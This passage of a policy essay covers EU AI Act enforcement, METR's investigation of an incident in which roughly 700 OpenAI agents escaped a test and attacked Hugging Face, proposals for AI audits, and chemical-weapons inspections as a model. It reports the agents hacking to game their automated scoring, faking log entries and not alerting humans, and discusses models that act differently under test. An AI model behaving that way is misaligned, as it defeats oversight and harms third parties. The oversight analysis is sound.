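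If a company's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the company's model. The office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The British AI Security Institute needs a developer's consent to run a similar test.

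Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that, intentionally or negligently, breaks its duties, ignores a request, gives a wrong or incomplete answer, denies access to a model or fails to take a required measure. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10bn could be fined €300m, compared with $1m per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its reply.

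The penalty for incomplete answers should discourage omissions like DuPont's in 1997, but the AI Office would also need a way to discover them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, in addition to its whistleblower tool. Those companies are a promising source because they use the models every day and may notice a fault that the developer has not reported.

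### Trade secrets and other countries

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This duty expressly covers trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

Deletion reduces the damage a thief could do, but it can also remove evidence about future risks. A test result that seems unremarkable in 2026 might help explain an accident in 2029. Whether the office still has that result will depend largely on how long it thinks it needs the file.

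Despite this protection, authorities can exchange information, issue warnings, and use the material in criminal or administrative proceedings. EU law also lets members of the public ask the Commission for documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission and EU governments may share confidential information with regulators in another country if the exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and if an arrangement with that country guarantees adequate confidentiality. This would matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where an American company's agents attacked a company with users all over the world. But the provision refers to "regulatory authorities", and neither the British institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, is a regulator. The office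 might therefore be unable to send a worrying result this way to the foreign specialists best able to check it, though it could share the result if the developer consented.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described two groups of recipients in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

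The first group consisted of some developers of "the most advanced" models, but Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission left out other developers with which it had already been in close contact. It asked the companies in the group how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

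The second group was more than 30 companies that the Commission asked about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Some reports merged the two. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, said that more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had received requests for information about systemic risk, but the Commission has not published a list of recipients.

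In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, which suggests the documents had not fully covered these points. By late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

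A company that volunteers documents chooses which incidents they cover. Even if OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was candid, the office could not learn from it how many other incidents there had been. A formal question about the total is harder to avoid, because the company risks a fine if it leaves an incident out.

### Why a request is not an investigation

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated in October that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials were trying to find out what had happened, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

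It still had not done so in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission can request information from a company it does not suspect of anything, and it sent dozens of requests in August. Formal proceedings, by contrast, would mean that it suspected a particular company of a breach and was considering a penalty. According to Euractiv, if a developer does not answer a first request, the Commission can issue another, and the developer then risks a fine for not replying.

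The Hugging Face breach took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so timing may complicate any case. The Commission gained that power on 2 August, and would probably find it easier to penalise a failure that continued after that date than one that ended before it.

### Does the Act cover an unreleased model?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the unreleased OpenAI prototype that did most of the hacking.

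The argument that the AI Act's duties do not apply to a model that never leaves the company rests mostly on the Act's wording. As Huxiu's commentary points out, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release.

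The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification rule gives this view some support, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

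The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that the developer later sells, because the duties could then extend back to its training. This solution does not work for a prototype that the developer never means to sell, which is the harder case and the one that arose in July.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not bind by themselves, excludes a developer's own model from the duties if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses are covered. A model that does essential work on a commercial product might be covered, and so might one that breaks into a system holding people's personal data.

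The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but they did so by escaping a test that OpenAI had planned for a closed environment. That escape would be hard to classify as a real-world test.

Andrš quotes OpenAI as saying that the internal model had "the broadest confirmed role", which implies that other models also took part. If OpenAI had already released any of those in the EU, the Commission may have a simpler argument, because the dispute over prototypes would not apply to them. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter have a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

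Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a product reaches the market. The wording seems to favour the companies for a true prototype, but the purpose of the rules favours the Commission, because a model can do as much damage from inside a laboratory as it can once released. If the Commission fines a developer, the EU's courts may have to decide between the two readings.

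### Was the breach a serious incident?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under EU law, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), requires one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
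- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The breach caused no injuries and limited financial damage, so it fits this list poorly unless the agents exposed personal data or a court interprets harm to property broadly. The definition also refers to an AI "system", meaning a finished application, while the duty to report falls on developers of models. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

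The Code of Practice covers the breach much more clearly, because it includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days. But the code is voluntary and cannot change the definition in the Act, so a developer that has not signed could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had made no formal report about another incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised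 message board.

The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, and by OpenAI's account nobody suffered serious harm in the RubyGems incident, so Soares goes too far in saying that the Act required the RubyGems report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly. The law creates an incentive to do so, because a vague threshold lets a company keep its less serious incidents to itself. The code calls for data on related near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

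### Can the AI Office check the answers?

In a November open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims on matters such as computing use and test results. The office's power to evaluate models helps it check test results, but using that power often would require skilled people and a lot of computing.

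In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but told Soares that the office lacks the resources, expertise and political backing to act immediately. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

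The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, and officials in Brussels can test a model remotely. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, however, officials cannot as easily read their internal messages or question an engineer who dismissed an alert. EU competition law lets officials search a company's premises, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give them no such power.

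The Commission controls access to a market of about 450 million people, which gives even a distant company a strong reason to answer. However, this power is poorly suited to preventing accidents in testing, because removing a product from sale does not stop the developer from using other models internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests clarifying which precautions regulators could require, which might include restricting a model's internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem.

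Developers reasonably complain that providing this information is a burden. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes that the August "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggested. A developer may also have to describe the same breach to the AI Office, an American state, the FTC and its customers, each with different questions and deadlines. Common forms would save work without reducing what authorities learn. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models above the computing threshold, which few small companies can afford to train.

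The Act does not require an independent investigation of a serious incident. Under the code, the developer analyses the causes itself. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model but does not have to, and evaluating the model would not explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

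## Outside investigators inside AI companies

In late July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face breach, though no law required it to. Two were from METR, a non-profit organisation that studies what frontier AI models can do and what risks they pose. The third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked as a METR contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on 26 August, together with OpenAI's own report. METR's report describes the terms of access in enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust the findings.

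### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read.

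OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Most concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. OpenAI itself asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Several subjects were out of scope:

- the agents' misbehaviour in training since May
- their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
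- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes

The last exclusion meant that METR could not assess the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, although that date fell within the agreed period.

The day before the two sides reached their agreement, METR published its view of what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that proposal, and OpenAI met only part of it.

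| What METR proposed | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | By the third visit, a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
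| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype too. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model to see whether it would misbehave again or do something worse.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It cut details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and some figures on the scale of the tests. METR's private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets.

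OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. METR also states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This lets readers know whether the missing material matters from someone who has seen it. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important finding, METR could have changed that statement. The terms were stricter a year earlier, when METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for a model that anyone can download. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) notes that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the text.

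### What the outsiders added

In its first public account, in July, OpenAI blamed two of its models for a hacking event, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The company promised a technical report but gave few details in the meantime. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

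METR counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. That belief seems to confuse models with agents, since a company can run one model as thousands of agents at once, but the mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had named only the models. The number matters for judging future risk because a single agent going wrong might be a fluke, but more than half of the agents on the board took part in this attack.

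METR also corrected early reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. A search of the transcripts found a few agents that briefly considered warning a human, but none that did.

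Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the specific instructions it had given the agents and real examples of their messages. METR summarised the instructions and quoted many of the messages, but OpenAI's report covered a longer period, including the months before the attack.

Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so an investigator cannot assume that a company's raw logs are accurate.

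The files OpenAI first supplied were also badly incomplete, and METR discovered this with a check that could be useful to any regulator. By the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The sample included 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

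METR drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the larger set. If agents in that set had written only 95% of all the messages, METR would have had about a 4% chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 to them.

There is no sign that OpenAI withheld the other transcripts to hide something. METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying collecting everything would take much longer. It found a way to provide most of the data after METR's next draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and the prospect of that statement being published may have influenced it.

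When DuPont answered EPA's request about PFOA in 1997, EPA had no second record to check the answer against. METR did have a second record, the message board, although OpenAI had supplied that too.

### How independent was the investigation?

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this pressure affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

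Critics commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, thought OpenAI had too much control. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another said no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite its authors back. A third argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly, because the agents had begun cooperating before the period it was allowed to examine.

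One commenter replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their access proved insufficient. METR had described the company in the report as "very forthcoming" with answers and data and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics are right about the scope. OpenAI itself says that the agents behind July's message board had trained while an earlier board was in use, so training is the obvious place to look for the cause, but METR could not examine it. If METR had withdrawn, however, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. METR's findings about what the agents did are fairly credible because they are specific and often unflattering to OpenAI's models, and because METR states what remains uncertain. The findings are not evidence that OpenAI handled the breach well, since METR did not assess that.

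A more technical weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Having another developer's model review the same material would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sharing confidential information with a competitor's model.

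METR still had access to at least one company after the report. Its list of publications includes an assessment of how AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. That is mildly encouraging, though METR had just embarrassed a different company.

### Proposals for regular audits

This kind of investigation starts after the damage is done. METR had already tried a more regular form of scrutiny in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or inventing results. An outsider with access to four companies can recognize a shared problem that each company might otherwise treat as an isolated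 fault. But all four took part voluntarily, and the report did not prevent the Hugging Face breach two months later.

METR does not call this auditing, and says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has not intended to claim to have audited anything. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI, an institute that campaigns for real audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues 2026) set out a detailed plan the same month. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and would probably gain business from the plan.

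The plan has four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's conclusion. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Estimated cost | What the audit can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | $1m or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
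| 3 (high) | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools |
| 4 (very high) | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors work for a few weeks or months and mostly trust what the company tells them. At level 2, they gather their own evidence and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. Levels 3 and 4 require continuous monitoring over years, and level 4 adds unannounced inspections and physical checks of computer chips. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at level 1 and the leading ones to reach level 2 soon. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

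The higher levels address the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), named after the carmaker whose diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor at level 1 or 2 assumes the company is not doing anything similar.

A level 1 audit of a product on sale would have revealed little about the unreleased prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. METR's investigation does not fit neatly into the scheme, because it used raw evidence, as a level 2 audit would, but covered much less of the company. The investigation's computing alone cost about as much as a whole level 1 audit is estimated to cost.

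Large developers can easily afford these sums, but qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would have to audit. The plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

Audit results can also go out of date within days if a developer changes its model. The plan would therefore attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version, and suspend the conclusion when those conditions no longer hold. That is sensible, but nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

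### Who pays the auditor, and who sees the report

At present, philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments, and the companies largely decide who carries them out and on what terms. Companies also usually choose and pay their financial auditors. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, but Brundage and colleagues say that financial audits still degenerated into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. An oversight board for AI auditors, which they propose, may therefore not be enough if AI companies keep choosing their auditors.

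Financial audits still have value despite this record. Investors rely on them, and an auditor who signs false accounts risks being sued or losing the right to practise. But financial auditors have agreed accounting rules to apply, while no generally accepted criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Financial auditors also have many more potential clients. Auditing rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only six AI developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

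Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. Insurers have good reason to want the truth because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have less reason to care about harm that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, although at level 3 they would forbid payment by the company under audit.

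Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but critics still doubted its independence because OpenAI controlled its access. A regulator that both paid auditors from a common fund and assigned them to companies would remove more of the pressure on them. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and companies might fairly want a say in who sees their most valuable secrets.

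Under the plan, the company's board and executives would see the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. At level 3, an oversight body would also receive the full report and could inspect the auditors' work. Under the White House accord, by contrast, auditors' reports go only to the companies' boards.

If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Milgrom's sceptical buyers reason the same way, but an auditor is much better placed to notice what is missing.

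### Answering a question without handing over the data

Companies often resist audits because they fear leaks, but auditors can sometimes inspect data without taking it away. METR has read the full version of one developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members may study a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions that could exploit the information. Both methods require the company to trust the people who see its confidential material.

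A newer method relies on a sealed computing environment, often called a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Suppose the British AI Security Institute has 500 secret questions that test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The institute will not show them to the developer, which could train its model to fail them. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, which a thief could copy. They could proceed as follows:

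1. Both sides read and approve a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and reports only the total.
2. They load the program into the enclave, and the chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running.
3. Each side checks the statement, then sends in its own material in encrypted form.
4. The program reports a score, say 310 out of 500, and erases everything else.

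Both sides learn that the model scored 62%, but the institute never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The program could also report a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The institute could later ask for the fingerprint of the model on sale and compare the two.

OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, using Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, by January 2026 it had done so only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

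The score would be genuine for the model that the developer loaded, but it could not show that the developer had no other, more dangerous model. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for the developer's computing power and look for undeclared training runs, which is technically hard. A sealed test also cannot detect whether a model deliberately did badly, and the arrangement fails if someone has tampered with the chip.

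The method has the same weakness with company records. Suppose OpenAI and METR had agreed in early August to run a sealed program that counted the attackers in the transcripts then available. It would have found at most about 285, when the true figure was around 700. METR found the gap because its staff could look through the records, question the people who had assembled them and request more records.

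## International bodies: chemical plant inspections and AI panels

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided which outsiders to invite in, what to show them and what they could publish. A chemical company has no such choice when inspectors arrive from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW, based in The Hague, administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. The international bodies that study AI can read what developers publish and ask for more, but developers can refuse.

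### How the treaty reaches private companies

The Convention binds governments, which pass their duties on to companies through national law. In the United States, a 1998 act lets the government require companies to file declarations and admit inspectors (Federal Register, 1999). In Britain, prosecutors can charge a company that keeps inadequate records or denies inspectors enough access. Some countries have no such law. According to the OPCW (2026), 131 members report having all the basic legislation, 36 have part of it, and the other 26 have none or have sent no information.

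Each year companies tell their government about the relevant chemicals they handle, and the government sends declarations to the OPCW. The treaty lists the most important chemicals in three schedules. The thresholds and notice periods below come from the UK National Authority's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| Category | Example | Which declared sites inspectors can visit | Minimum notice |
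|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any production facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
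| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Most of those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

The last category covers plants that have never made a listed chemical but have equipment versatile enough to make one. Inspectors can therefore visit a plant because of what it could make, which is unusual among the reporting systems described so far.

The OPCW chooses sites with an algorithm that weighs the apparent risk and the date of the last visit. British Schedule 2 sites get an inspection every three or four years on average. The treaty also limits the number of inspections in each country. Under American regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals can receive a combined total of at most 20 inspections a year.

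### One inspection, from notice to report

Suppose a British factory uses about 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. The OPCW notifies the British government at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach the factory, and an official phones the company at once. Two to four inspectors fly in with sealed bags of equipment. Officials check the equipment against an approved list and stay with the inspectors throughout the visit.

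The company starts with a briefing of up to three hours, because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes and the inspectors know little about the plant beforehand. The inspectors then propose a plan, and they have up to 96 hours for the inspection. They typically ask to see production areas, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and the first-aid room, where an unusual stock of antidotes would be a clue.

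The inspectors also calculate a mass balance to check that the amount of the chemical that came in equals the amount that went out or stayed. Say the factory started the year with 5 tonnes in stock and bought 50. Its records show that 46 tonnes went into ink, 2 were sold and 1 was lost as waste, so the warehouse should hold 6. If it holds only 3, the company has to explain the missing 3.

Inspectors need invoices, production logs and stock records for this calculation, but not the rest of the ink recipe. The factory can therefore use managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors check a fact while the site protects unrelated secrets. The factory may cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. It can also let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random, so they get a fair sample without seeing everything.

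Inspectors occasionally ask for a chemical sample. Factory staff take it while the inspectors watch, and it is normally analysed on site. The OPCW's instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. The inspectors learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning what else is in the sample. Sealed computing environments for testing AI models use the same idea.

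A company that uses managed access must still show that it complies, and the British guide warns firms that using it routinely will arouse suspicion. If inspectors cannot complete the mass balance or see enough of the site, they record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member state that the country is breaking the treaty. This is a good way to handle a company's ambiguous silence, because the Convention treats a gap in the evidence as a finding. By contrast, when DuPont left its placenta data out of its reply to EPA, the omission had no consequences for the company until someone else found the data.

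The inspectors draft a report within 24 hours of finishing, and the company and the officials check it for mistakes and sensitive information. Officials make sure the team has erased its hard drives and takes no documents without the company's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks. Small discrepancies, such as a wrong address or product code, are common, and the company corrects them in its next declaration.

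### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

Chemical companies helped shape these rules. Trade associations advised negotiators during the 1980s, and in 1989 governments and industry met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. Around the same time, several governments ran trial inspections at working chemical plants, and Britain rehearsed short-notice inspections at its own military sites. These trials let negotiators find out what inspectors needed to see, and what a site could safely keep hidden, before they settled the text in 1992.

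The treaty's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs and to have staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission handles disputes over leaks. A report template from the OPCW (2015) has four markings, from "unclassified" to "highly protected", and according to the British guide, the company must agree to the marking on its preliminary report. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the law that implements the treaty is a crime.

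These rules do not stop hackers. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that the organisation blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months, and that a successful attack could expose confidential information.

Trade restrictions gave companies another reason to cooperate. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a company whose government stayed out risked losing customers. Honest chemical companies also had little to lose from a ban, because they did not sell nerve gas. AI developers are in a harder position because customers often pay for the same abilities that worry governments, such as finding flaws in software.

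### Many routine inspections, no challenge inspections

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). In 2025 it met its target of 200 inspections, which took place in 39 countries. Of these, 130 were at plants making unlisted chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites.

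The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 but warned in March that travel costs, security problems and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing them. Its whole annual budget is less than the cost of developing one leading AI model, and its finances got worse later in the year. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by late November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83m budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and would pause operational activities in December.

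Routine inspections mostly check what a country has declared. Singapore Customs tells companies that these inspections are "cooperative in nature and are not investigative". Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. The inspected country has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, can stop the inspection.

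No country has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years they have been available, probably in part for political reasons. A government that demands one publicly accuses another, may reveal what its spies know, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the threat is weak after so long without use.

The system can miss what a government hides, as it did in Syria, which joined in 2013. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the weapons Syria declared, but could never verify that the declaration was complete. It later confirmed that the Syrian government had continually tried to mislead it. That government fell in December 2024, and by March 2026 inspectors believed that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the weapons programme. Evidence disappeared even though the new government was cooperative.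 In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly for destruction at a scrapyard.

In the Syrian case, a government hid a military programme, so the case is weak evidence of how well inspections work on private companies. It is still relevant to AI because armed forces want the same models that companies sell.

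### How two panels learn about AI

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of over 30 people writes the report and has full control of the text. Its secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

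Company reviewers can point out mistakes about their own models, and the writers decide whether to correct them. The writers summarise existing research and cannot make a company hand over an unpublished test. They acknowledge that developers keep much to themselves, but some of the gaps the report describes have other causes. For example, the report finds that AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

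The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Under the resolution, the panel assesses existing research without prescribing policy, and it has no power to question a company, enter its offices or test its models. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His role in both bodies helps them avoid duplicating work but makes them less of an independent check on each other.

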